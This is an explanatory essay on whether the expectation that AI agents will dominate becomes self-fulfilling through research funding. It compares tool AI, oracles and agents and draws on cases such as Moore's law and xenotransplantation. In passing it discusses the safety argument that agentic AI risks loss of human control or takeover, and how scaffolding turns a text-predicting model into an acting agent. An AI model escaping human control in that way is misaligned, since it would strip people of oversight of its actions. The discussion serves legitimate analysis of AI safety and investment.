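# Self-fulfilling expectations that AI agents will win, and their effect on research investment

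## Tools, agents and the forecast that agents will win

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps, with little human approval of each. Until recently, most of the AI that people used ranked search results, translated text or answered questions, and a person decided what to do with the output. At the end of 2024, companies began to market agents as the next big advance, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Within months, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act across almost every task a person can do.

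Many investors, executives and researchers now expect agents to become the dominant form of advanced AI (the "agent forecast"). Some of the people who make this forecast also decide which kind of AI to fund.

### One journey, four designs

Suppose a traveller has to be in Edinburgh by noon on Friday.

A tool AI computes and displays information or options and leaves the action to a person. For example, it might list the trains, flights and coaches that would get a traveller to a destination on time, with fares and changes, and put the best one at the top. The traveller then decides whether to buy a ticket.

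An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. For example, a traveller asks for the last train that arrives before noon, and the oracle answers that it is the 6.15.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues have proposed a design called Scientist AI. It models the world and gives probabilities for statements, without pursuing goals in that world. If a user asks how likely the 6.15 train is to run more than twenty minutes late, given engineering works on the line, it returns a probability, such as 0.2, and nothing in its design favours either outcome.

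An agent is told to get a traveller to Edinburgh by noon on Friday. It compares the options, logs in to a booking site and pays for a train ticket. When the operator cancels the train on Thursday night, the agent books a flight instead, quite possibly while the traveller is asleep.

Tool AI, oracles and Scientist AI are all non-agentic designs, meaning that their builders intend them not to pursue goals through actions in the world. These categories overlap, and Bengio and colleagues describe Scientist AI as similar to earlier proposals for oracles. For questions about investment, the important distinction is between all of these designs and agents.

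### Google Maps and the last line of code

The term "tool AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, for assuming that any such AI would be an agent. Karnofsky (2012), *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, gave the counterexample of Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps has no overall goal that would be served by tricking the user.

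Karnofsky then described both kinds of system as two-step programs, where P is the quantity to maximise (for a driver, perhaps trip speed), D is the existing data, and A is an action.

- Tool: calculate which A would maximise P, given D. Then display A, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well.
- Agent: calculate which A would maximise P, given D. Then execute A.

The tool and agent versions of a program do the same calculation, but the tool displays the resulting plan and the agent executes it. Programmers can choose the display version wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, and Karnofsky thought they could do this for most or all software of the time. But a contributor to the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* pointed out that, on the same assumption, anyone can also convert a tool into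 an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" throughout.

Karnofsky insisted that a tool in this sense was not an oracle. The oracles in the literature had goals of their own, and their designers had to either confine them or give them exactly the right desire to be helpful. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute did not accept this distinction, and his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) classified tool AI under "planning Oracles".

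It still takes little code to turn a large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, from a tool into an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy and illustrate each with a line of code.

| Level in Mitchell and colleagues | Line of code | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Everything after the output |
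| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | How each path works |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | What functions the program runs |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | Nothing |

The word "tool" can mislead here because it means different things in "tool call" and "tool AI". In the "tool call" row, a tool is a function that the model can trigger, such as a search engine or a calendar. A model that calls many tools is therefore moving away from being a tool AI.

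Karnofsky's two steps leave out the `while` loop in the fourth row of the table, so his agent executes one action and stops. The agent that rebooks a cancelled train needs the loop to keep going and to use the result of each step to choose the next.

Building a working agent product can take much more than adding a line such as `execute_next_step()` to a tool AI. The system needs training on long tasks to choose sensibly at step forty after an error at step twelve, and a commercial service also needs payment arrangements and someone responsible for its mistakes. If the added line were the only difference, money spent on agents would improve tool AI just as much, and an expectation that agents will win could not hold tool AI back. The more the two designs need different training, data and people, the more it matters which one investors expect to win.

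Google has meanwhile been adding agentic features to Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, though the app still displays routes and leaves the driving to the user. In August 2026 Miriam Daniel, who runs Google Maps, announced "agentic capabilities" for Ask Maps, the app's conversational feature, in *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026). Ask Maps can find restaurants along the user's route and put a dish in the cart, and the user then reviews and completes the order. Since November it can also phone a business or go online to book a car repair, a beauty treatment or a pet appointment, though only in the United States so far, as Steele (2026) reports in *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*.

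A tool that only displays driving directions still affects the world. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen observes that directions are meant to be followed, and that when enough drivers follow them the traffic changes, sometimes for the worse. Tool AI keeps a person between the calculation and the action but cannot make that person think, and a driver who takes every turn without thinking has effectively handed over the decision.

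### Three meanings of "agentic"

People who call a system agentic may be talking about how its developers trained it, what they allow it to do, or whether it pursues goals. These often go together, which is why one word has come to cover them all, but a system can be agentic in one sense and not in another.

Branwen distinguishes agents from tools largely by how they are trained. Agents in that essay learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the reward that follows, while tools learn from fixed data to classify or predict. Mitchell and colleagues base their levels on how much control the user cedes. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, "affordances" (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it favours one outcome in its environment over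 another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier that simply fits the probabilities in its data is not, but it has a very modest preference if its designers tell it to give one category double weight.

A goal-directed chess program that learned from reward may have permission only to print a suggested move, while a fraud detector with no goals may have permission to freeze bank accounts. Language models are the most important case. As Bengio and colleagues note, a model that has learned only to predict human text has no goal in this sense. But a developer can write a goal into the input at every turn, and the model will then produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written. With ordinary software to carry out the output (called scaffolding), the whole system works as an agent, although nobody trained the model to be one.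 Bengio and colleagues admit that their own design, Scientist AI, has the same weakness, because a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next, carry out the answer and feed back what happened.

One language model can therefore serve as a tool or as an agent, and companies sell it as both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a version of GPT-6 Pro in the ordinary chat tab, where people ask questions, that can also carry out tasks with plugins and run several agents in parallel. Permissions are set separately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* (2026), users of OpenAI's workplace agents decide which tools and data each agent can reach and when it needs approval, for example before sending an email. If a user requires approval for every action, the agent works mostly as a tool.

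Removing a model's permission to act does not change its training. Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically make language models goal-directed after the text-prediction stage, by tuning them to follow instructions and by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. A chatbot that only answers questions may therefore be a goal-directed model without permission to act. Investment in chatbots does not necessarily fund non-agentic designs, and some of it pays for the next agent.

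### What the forecast claims

The agent forecast is the claim that agents will become the dominant form of advanced AI. Under this forecast, the most capable systems will be ones that act, most of the money and talent will go into building them, and AI that only answers, predicts or advises will play a minor role. People often make weaker or vaguer claims that sound similar.

Andile Ngcaba, who chairs the investment firm Convergence Partners, said in 2026 that "agents will supersede humans on the internet before 2030" (Malinga, 2026, *AI agents to outnumber humans online by 2029*). His forecast is about the number of agents, so it could come true even if the best systems in medicine or science still give advice to people. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads ChatGPT at OpenAI, predicted in a podcast interview that agents will perform most actions on the internet (nextbigwhat, 2026, *OpenAI's head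 of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken*). This is closer to a forecast that agents will win, because it concerns what agents do rather than how many there are, but it is also compatible with powerful tools.

In June 2026, a senior OpenAI employee put the forecast more bluntly, telling the Financial Times that "chat is dead" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says “chat is dead” and plans to rebuild ChatGPT*, 2026). This claim that one form of AI displaces another came with a product plan. OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT's biggest overhaul since its launch in 2022, from a chatbot that answers questions into an app built around agents. The company was doing this ahead of a planned stock-market listing and to compete better with rivals such as Anthropic (Goria, *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*, 2026). The forecast may not have caused the overhaul,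 since OpenAI may have been responding to what its customers were willing to pay for. Still, when a company of that size acts on its view of where AI is going, it makes that outcome somewhat more likely.

### Two questions about the forecast

Does the forecast that agents will win steer enough money, hiring and planning towards agents to help make it come true? It could do so even if agents are useful, because a design can have real advantages and still owe part of its lead to the widespread expectation that it would lead.

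The other question is whether arguments that tool AI cannot last have discouraged people who worry about agents from working on tools, oracles and designs like Scientist AI. Some AI safety researchers and writers have long argued that usefulness and competition will push people to turn tools into agents. Branwen uses the old example of Google Maps, arguing that people want to be at their destination and that good advice about the route is a poor substitute. On this view, a world that relies on tool AI is a "highly unstable equilibrium". Karnofsky was already complaining in 2012 that the Singularity Institute had published practically nothing that addressed the tool idea and explained why it would fail.

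The answers matter because the designs may differ greatly in safety. Karnofsky thought that a general AI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same AI as an agent. Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to people grow as users cede more control. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system poses the dangers they fear only if it has intelligence, affordances and goals together, so removing any one would address most of the ways people could lose control of it. Branwen is unconvinced, because a person who checks each answer can still miss a harmful one, and checks less as trust grows. Even if non-agentic designs are not perfectly safe, it still matters whether they had a fair trial.

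If agents are winning only because people expect them to, people can still change the outcome. A funder or government that backed an alternative early enough might shift expectations as well as research. If agents would win whatever people expected, the same money would probably do more good making agents safe. But expectations could easily have little effect on whether agents lead and a large effect on how far behind the alternatives fall.

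The two questions can also have different answers. Safety researchers control a small part of the money in AI, and they might have persuaded one another not to pursue tool AI without influencing any large company. The companies could have rushed into agents even if no one on their boards had heard of the argument.

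## What makes a forecast self-fulfilling

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. His example was an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Each depositor hurries to withdraw savings before the others do. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by the end of the next day the rumour is true. The depositors can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right. By contrast, a prediction of when Halley's comet will return cannot be self-fulfilling, because it does not alter the comet's orbit.

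The forecast that AI agents will win could fulfill itself if investors who believe it fund agents, and the money makes agents good enough to win. But Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires a belief that is false at the start, and nobody knows whether this one was, because agents might have won without the extra investment.

The bank example has the same problem. Daya Krishna objected in 1971 that a healthy bank depends on belief as much as a failing one, because it stays open only while depositors think it is sound. Healy (2006), in *The Scottish Verdict*, concludes from this that a self-fulfilling belief need not be false in any useful sense. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore writes "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. To apply this test, one imagines changing only the belief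 and asks whether the outcome changes.

Real bank runs often aren't self-fulfilling. Biggs reviews studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, on which Merton based his story of a bank run. The banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Solvent banks could survive a run because their large depositors were better informed and didn't panic. What Merton described can happen, but banks seem to have rarely failed that way. Likewise, the forecast that AI agents will win might not be self-fulfilling, even though it fits Merton's story well.

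### Putting a number on it

Let b be the probability that people assign to agents winning, and let F(b) be the probability that agents do win when people believe b. The forecast is self-fulfilling to the extent that F rises with b.

Let F(p) be the probability that AI agents win when people put that probability at p. Suppose people now put it at 0.9 and are right, so F(0.9) = 0.9. If F(0.2) = 0.85, raising people's estimate from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 5 percentage points to the agents' chance of winning. If F(0.2) = 0.3, it adds 60 points, and most of the agents' chance of winning comes from people expecting them to win. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured F.

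This definition makes self-fulfilment a matter of degree, as Kopec (2011) recommends in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*. Earlier philosophers had required that announcing a prediction be enough to guarantee the outcome. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each decide by tossing a coin. Jones needs all ten coins to win, so Smith's chance is above 99.9%. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, which raises Jones's chance to above 99.9%. The announcement did not guarantee that Jones would win, since all ten coins could still favour Smith, but it would be odd to deny that it was self-fulfilling.

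Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on, a condition the F(b) definition leaves out. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. An investor who says "agents will win because everyone is funding them" also understands what is going on. That investor's money has the same effect on research as money from someone who thinks agents are simply better, so the condition does not matter here.

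F describes what happens when belief changes and nothing else does. In practice, people often become more confident in agents because a new agent has done something impressive, and the same advance directly improves the agents' chances. Belief and success would then rise together even if belief had no effect. Also, b combines many people's beliefs into one number, but the beliefs of those who allocate research budgets matter far more than everyone else's. The definition of "winning" needs a deadline, because a forecast can change when agents win without changing whether they do.

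### Where belief and outcome agree

A fixed point is a value of b for which F(b) = b, so people's belief is correct once they hold it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one fixed point always exists if F is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the proof with a drawing of a square. Belief runs along the bottom and outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. A dashed diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the two are equal. The graph of F crosses the square from the left edge to the right edge. If it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, and every point where it does is a fixed point.

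A curve can also cross the diagonal more than once. The illustrative values below keep F(0.2) = 0.3 and F(0.9) = 0.9 and follow an S-shape between them.

| What people believe, b | Chance that agents win, F(b) | What well-informed people do next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | Raise their estimate |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | Keep it |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | Lower it |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Keep it, until something disturbs it |
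| 0.75 | 0.82 | Raise it |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep it |

If people start at 0.5, they are too confident. They lower their estimate, which lowers the agents' chances further, and so on until belief settles at 0.35. If they start at 0.75, the same process raises their estimate to 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable because belief that starts slightly above or below it moves further away. F could have this shape if each investor does better by backing whichever design the others back.

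Merton's depositors were wrong when they joined the queue, but here forecasts of 0.35 and 0.9 are each correct if people believe them. Checking a forecast's accuracy therefore cannot show that agents had to win.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who study machine-learning models that change the data they are later tested on, compare stable points to echo chambers. The data people see at such a point do not contradict their beliefs, and generally do not show how a different model would have done. Investors in a world at 0.9 would see many well-funded agents and few well-funded tools, and would learn little about how good the tools could have been with the same money.

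But belief can matter a lot even when there is only one fixed point. If F is a straight line through the same two values, 0.3 at a belief of 0.2 and 0.9 at a belief of 0.9, it crosses the diagonal only at 0.9. Someone who talked the whole industry down to 0.2 would cut the agents' chances to 0.3 for a while, but people would notice that 0.2 was too low, and belief would climb back to 0.9. Someone would have to keep pushing to hold belief down, whereas with the S-shaped curve the effect of a single large push could last.

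### Forecasts that only look self-fulfilling

An accurate forecast of an eclipse is not self-fulfilling, because the eclipse happens whatever people believe, so F is flat. The same would be true of the forecast that AI agents will win if their advantages were so large that they would win even if hardly anyone expected it.

A plan differs from a self-fulfilling forecast. When a company announces a product that it can build on its own, its decision explains both the announcement and the product. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, makes a related distinction between constituting something and causing it. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, whereas a theory changes the economy only if people learn of it and act on it. OpenAI's intention to rebuild ChatGPT around agents is a plan, and OpenAI does not need anyone else to believe in it. But rivals are acting on a forecast if they take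 the plan as a sign that agents will win and shift their own budgets in response.

A forecast may also affect only the timing of an outcome. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, is perhaps the best-known forecast to have become a target. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes how the law lets firms aim for the same thing without knowing exactly what the others are doing. Moore came to see it as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Without the target, chips might still have reached the same density, but later. Likewise, belief could strongly affect the probability that agents win by 2030 but hardly affect the probability that they ever win.

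Hype can also attract a lot of money and still fail. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons, but he never tried to make the trades. Biggs treats the scheme as a natural experiment, because the investment could not produce anything. Ponzi paid early investors with later investors' deposits. Deposits quadrupled every month, and in July about 20,000 people invested. For a few months the belief in high returns produced high returns, and then the scheme collapsed. Investors who expect shares in companies that build agents to rise could likewise push up the price by buying them, but higher share prices would not make the agents work.

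Finally, F can fall as b rises. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". For example, drivers who hear a forecast that a road will be quiet switch to it and fill it up. Similarly, a widely believed warning that agents are about to take over could make a takeover less likely if it led governments to restrict them.

Written predictions about AI may also influence the behaviour of models later trained on them, but this effect works through training data rather than investment.

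### How far a theory can make itself true

Sociologists have studied something close to this in finance. Donald MacKenzie, of the University of Edinburgh, uses "performativity" to describe how using an economic theory can change what it describes. He distinguishes several grades of performativity, which Mäki quotes in full and are summarized below.

- Generic performativity: people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use the theory.
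- Effective performativity: their use of it has some effect on the economy.
- Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: their use of it makes the economy more like the theory's description.
- Counterperformativity: their use of it makes the economy less like the description.

MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, which gives a price for options (rights to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price). The Merton in the name is the sociologist's son. Healy explains that Fischer Black, who helped devise the model, sold sheets of calculated prices that traders in Chicago could consult on the trading floor. They looked for pairs of options on the same share where, according to the model, one was too cheap compared with the other. Trading on the difference pushed prices towards the model's values. Economists tested the model by looking for the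 same discrepancies, so the traders' use of the model helped it pass those tests.

Whether this amounts to self-fulfilment is still disputed. *On Performativity* (2017) argues that the model never became self-fulfilling and cites the stock market crash of October 1987 as proof. Healy thinks that MacKenzie leans towards the Scottish verdict of "Not Proven" when he is judging the evidence rather than arguing the case.

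Belief also has limits, as MacKenzie acknowledges and Healy stresses. If Black and his colleague Myron Scholes had made an algebra mistake and arrived at double the correct price, traders who relied on the formula would have lost money, others would have exploited them, and the formula would not have lasted. It succeeded partly because it was a real discovery about how to price options.

The agent forecast is performative in the generic sense because companies use it to make plans. It is almost certainly effective too. Ortmann points out in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* that it is hard to have one without the other, since the people who use a theory are themselves part of the economy. An investor who moves money into agents because of the forecast has already changed the pattern of investment. It is still unclear whether the forecast is Barnesian, meaning that F rises with b,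 and if so by how much.

Belief can probably affect the outcome more in AI research than it did in options trading. A trader with a bad formula soon starts losing money, but a funder who backs the wrong design may wait years to find out, and if a better design never got funding, no one records a loss. Aircraft navigation is a closer parallel than options trading because it involved a choice between technologies. MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* examines how the laser gyroscope came to dominate that field and, according to a review in Books & Culture, finds that this was largely the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

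Only some forecasts can become self-fulfilling. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review that MacKenzie co-wrote, lists conditions such as a credible representation, legitimate proponents and a receptive audience. A forecast from the head of a leading AI company meets these far more easily than the same forecast from an unknown blogger.

### Why "it came true" proves nothing

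Suppose agents do win. The probability of that outcome was 0.9 both in the illustration where belief accounts for 5 points and in the one where it accounts for 60. The two cases differ only in what would have happened at a belief of 0.2, which nobody observed. Because a win was equally likely in both cases, it should not shift anyone's opinion about which one is real.

A victory may also be weaker evidence than it looks that agents have an intrinsic advantage, meaning that they would be better than the alternatives given equal investment. Kopec shows why with a three-voter election between X and Y. An analyst theorizes that the first voter will choose X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst says nothing and the other two voters toss coins, X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X is three times as likely under the theory. If the analyst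 announces the prediction and this persuades the second voter to choose X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win is only twice as likely under the theory. Kopec also gives cases in which an announcement makes the evidence stronger or turns it against the theory.

People who believe a self-fulfilling forecast also have little reason to look for this problem, because the forecast comes true. Forecasters normally discover their mistakes when a prediction fails, but King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, note that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

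### What would count as evidence

One useful sign of a self-fulfilling forecast would be money and staff moving to agents before agents worked well, and agents then improving because of it. That order of events does not prove the forecast caused the improvement, since all research spending comes before results and a shrewd investor buys early. Studies of schools suggest a better test. Researchers in Michigan used teachers' expectations to predict pupils' later mathematics results, after allowing for the pupils' earlier results. Biggs reports that the expectations had an effect of their own, though a modest one for most pupils, and were usually accurate in the first place. For AI, researchers could check whether funders' confidence in a design predicts its performance some years later, after allowing for how well it worked when the funders made their decision. Any remaining effect could still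 reflect good private information, so the test works best when investors' reasons are on record.

Those reasons might include other funders' bets. King and Mertens list herd instinct among the reasons people treat a prediction as credible. If a funder's investment memo defends a bet on agents by citing rivals' bets, and says little about sales or test results, the funder's belief rests mostly on other funders' beliefs. Biggs describes an experiment that shows how strong this effect can be. Researchers reversed the displayed popularity of songs on a music website, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. Listeners followed the false rankings, and the songs that had been least popular gained downloads at the expense of the most popular, though the very best songs recovered over time. Copying can also be sensible, because other investors may know something, as the large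 depositors in Chicago did. Herding shows only that b reinforces itself. Showing that F rises with b would also require evidence that the extra money improved agents more than it improved the alternatives.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing places or periods in which both beliefs and outcomes differed. Merton made such a comparison. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, calling them strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so many did become strikebreakers. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared.

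However, the belief may not have caused the exclusion. In the related case of segregated schooling, Biggs suspects that white people's belief in Black inferiority was more an excuse for hatred and fear than a reason for what they did. Similarly, a company may build agents to save on wages and cite the forecast because it sounds better. Changing the forecast would then do little to change the spending.

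Deposit insurance comes closer to a clean test of the effect of fear, because it can calm depositors without directly changing the loans a bank has already made. Only some American states had it in the 1920s, and Biggs cites an estimate that it halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of runs. But runs accounted for only a small share of all suspensions.

A similar case in AI would be a government or foundation that guaranteed long-term funding for non-agentic designs, whatever the rest of the industry expected. If those designs then closed much of the gap with agents, expectations had probably been holding them back. Comparing whole countries would be harder, because investors everywhere follow the same few companies, and if they all share a belief, there is no country without it to use as a comparison.

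## How promises about a technology become research agendas

The forecast that AI agents will win can affect AI research only if people turn it into grants, jobs and deadlines. Sociologists have studied how this happened with other technologies, from industrial filters to pig organs for human patients. Two standard references in this field, the sociology of expectations, are *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Brown and Michael recommend studying what people achieve by making a prediction, such as raising money or getting others to follow the same plan, rather than whether the prediction is correct.

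### From promise to requirement

In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, Harro van Lente (1993) argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. People first say that the technology could do something, and some years later others come under pressure because it doesn't do it yet.

Van Lente's cases included membranes, thin barriers that let some molecules through and block others. Suppose an engineer says membranes could separate industrial gases with half the energy of existing methods. The table shows how this invented promise might reach three people.

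| Step | Funder | Head of a laboratory | Doctoral student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone voices a promise | Hears about membranes at a conference | Notices that some of the lab's work already involves membranes | Has not chosen a topic |
| Others have to take a position | Asks what rival countries are funding | Joins in, or prepares a reason for staying out | Asks which topics lead to jobs |
| The promise enters agendas and budgets | Opens a membrane programme | Rewrites a grant proposal to fit it | Takes a post that the programme pays for |
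| The promise hardens into a requirement | Asks for a 50% energy saving within five years | Plans experiments around that figure | Drops an interesting result that doesn't help to reach it |
| Funders judge researchers by the requirement | Renews the grant or ends it | Reports progress and promises more | Needs results on membranes to get the next job |

The second step creates much of the pressure in this cycle, because anyone who ignores a promise that competitors may be acting on may have to defend that decision later. Van Lente also found that decision-makers in companies and government already assumed some new technology would bring progress, so they seldom asked whether to back one at all and focused on which to choose.

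By the fourth step, researchers can no longer easily test the original promise. For example, a student who suspects that an older method is better cannot use a membrane grant to find out.

In van Lente's case study of a research project at the chemical company Akzo, expectations shaped the research agenda and also protected the project. Most new technologies need some protection because they usually work badly at first. But people protect the projects they expect to succeed, so an equally poor early result in an unfashionable field may end a project.

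### A field that began as a label

Van Lente and the Dutch science scholar Arie Rip published the membrane case separately in 1998, as *The Rise of Membrane Technology*. Van Lente had attended exhibitions, conferences and lectures and interviewed people in the field. They kept asking what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far companies in California had got, because they were afraid of missing an opportunity. This contradicted the standard view that engineers find a problem and then look for a solution.

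"Membrane technology" was at first largely a name for a promising field that barely existed. Policymakers used it to group separate uses of membranes, such as water purification and kidney dialysis, into one field in which a country could lead or lag. Funding became available under that name, researchers became interested, and competitors felt that they had to respond. Each group could then cite the others' activity as proof that membrane technology was real. One interviewee even counted van Lente's own research as evidence, reasoning that membrane technology had to be worth taking into account if someone at a university was writing its history.

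The study provides less evidence about how much all this activity improved membranes, because van Lente and Rip had no comparison country where nobody adopted the label. Membranes also turned out to be very useful, and now produce most of the world's desalinated water, so engineers might well have developed them without a shared label.

### Moore's law and the roadmaps

Moore's law is the strongest case of a forecast that an industry organised itself to fulfil. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, though it probably had little influence in its first decade. In 1965 Gordon Moore drew a line through five data points and predicted that by 1975 the most economical chip would have 65,000 components, which proved quite accurate. In 1975 he slowed the expected rate from doubling every year to doubling every two years, and later said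 of that forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it."

Moore said this in an interview with Mollick (2006), who argues that Moore's law looks more accurate than it was because people kept changing the rate and the type of chip they counted. Moore's 1975 chart also had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible and could find none from those years.

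Firms found it harder to depart from this pace after memory chips became a standard product in the late 1970s. The cost of making a chip fell quickly as production grew, so the first firms to sell a new generation could undercut those that came later. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, which held about 64,000 bits each, most American firms tried techniques meant for the generation after that and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they controlled three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Mollick concludes that firms now had to innovate no slower and no faster than the curve.

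Each firm's best pace therefore depended on the pace it expected from its rivals, so a shared forecast could help to fulfil itself. But fear of the next Japanese chip would have had much the same effect on a firm that had never heard of Moore.

In 1992 the American chip industry began to write the expected pace into a common plan. About 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days, with Moore as general chair, and worked out what each stage of chipmaking would need to achieve over the next 15 years. A second meeting updated this roadmap in 1994. Many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years, according to Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*. But the participants couldn't agree on how it would slow down, so the organisers assumed that it would continue at the same pace.

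That assumption then affected budgets. The US government used the roadmap to help set priorities for its chip research. SEMATECH, a research consortium of government and industry, turned the forecast into a requirement by adopting the roadmap as a strategic plan and arranging its programmes to match. The 1992 roadmap also reported that investment was out of balance between manufacturing and areas such as design and testing, which led SEMATECH's board to start new work in those areas in 1993.

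Some of the people behind the plan had a commercial interest in it. Intel, which Moore co-founded, could keep up with the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and close associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps to steer those companies, and how this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. The 1992 roadmap covered only mainstream silicon technology, so it left out researchers working on promising chips made of other materials.

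### What the forecast could not do

A more ambitious target did not make the industry move faster. In 1991 the US government co-sponsored a workshop on how to make chips with features of 0.12 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) by 2000, about one generation ahead of schedule. People in the industry generally thought they could speed up, but some questioned whether it would be worth the money. A year later, the industry's roadmap scheduled 0.12 microns for 2004.

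Customers also had to want the chips. Mollick describes the demand for memory as almost unlimited, with many buyers upgrading at every generation. Without those sales, few firms could have paid for the next step, however firmly they believed in it.

The predicted progress also had to be physically possible, and the industry's expectations about that were sometimes wrong. Engineers expected photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s. Some firms developed expensive replacements, but photolithography kept improving. Moore's 1975 forecast relied on a new type of memory called the charge-coupled device, which failed because natural background radiation disturbed it.

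People still disagree about how much the forecast contributed. IEEE Spectrum contrasts two views. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks that the trend comes from the materials and that people can do little to change its speed. A writer named Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the leading institutions agreed to uphold. The rapid growth before 1975, when apparently nobody was planning around the law, supports Kelly. The roadmaps support Brock, at least on timing and on which technologies were funded. The forecast probably helped coordinate separate projects, but it is much less likely to have made smaller chips possible.

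### Pig organs and high-definition television

Van Lente's thesis also covers the worldwide race for high-definition television, as an example of how strongly people believe in technological progress in general. Japan and Europe each backed an analogue system, and digital television made both obsolete. Viewers eventually got the sharper pictures that had been predicted, but not from the designs that governments had chosen.

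Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, disappointed more people. In the early 1990s researchers hoped that new methods for adding human genes to pigs would prevent hyperacute rejection, the human immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ. One British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. A researcher told Brown and Michael that the field attracted a lot of money, partly because a large drug company saw a huge market for medicines that suppress the immune system. A government regulator recalled the general feeling that once they had dealt with hyperacute rejection it would be "plain sailing". But there were further immune barriers to overcome.

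The promise of transplanting whole animal organs into people shaped the field even though it failed. A regulator explained that the official committee on xenotransplantation had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone was thinking about whole organs. Animal cells might also have been useful for treating the brain, but that possibility received less attention.

Interest in transplanting pig organs into people has since returned. In 2022 surgeons in Baltimore transplanted a heart from a pig with ten genetic modifications into a man, who lived for about two months. So the enthusiasts of the 1990s may have been wrong mainly about the date. Their investment in research on immune rejection could not guarantee a solution by 1996.

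### The cost of disappointment

When hopes for pig organ transplants collapsed, many researchers became discouraged and left the field. Kidney patients' associations, which had campaigned hard for the technology, stopped campaigning. A field that loses researchers and supporters this way can struggle to raise money even for work that would succeed, because funders remember that the last promise failed.

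Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs who promote a technology can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether it works. If it fails, investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the loss, while the entrepreneurs move on to the next speculative field. They therefore have little reason to make modest promises.

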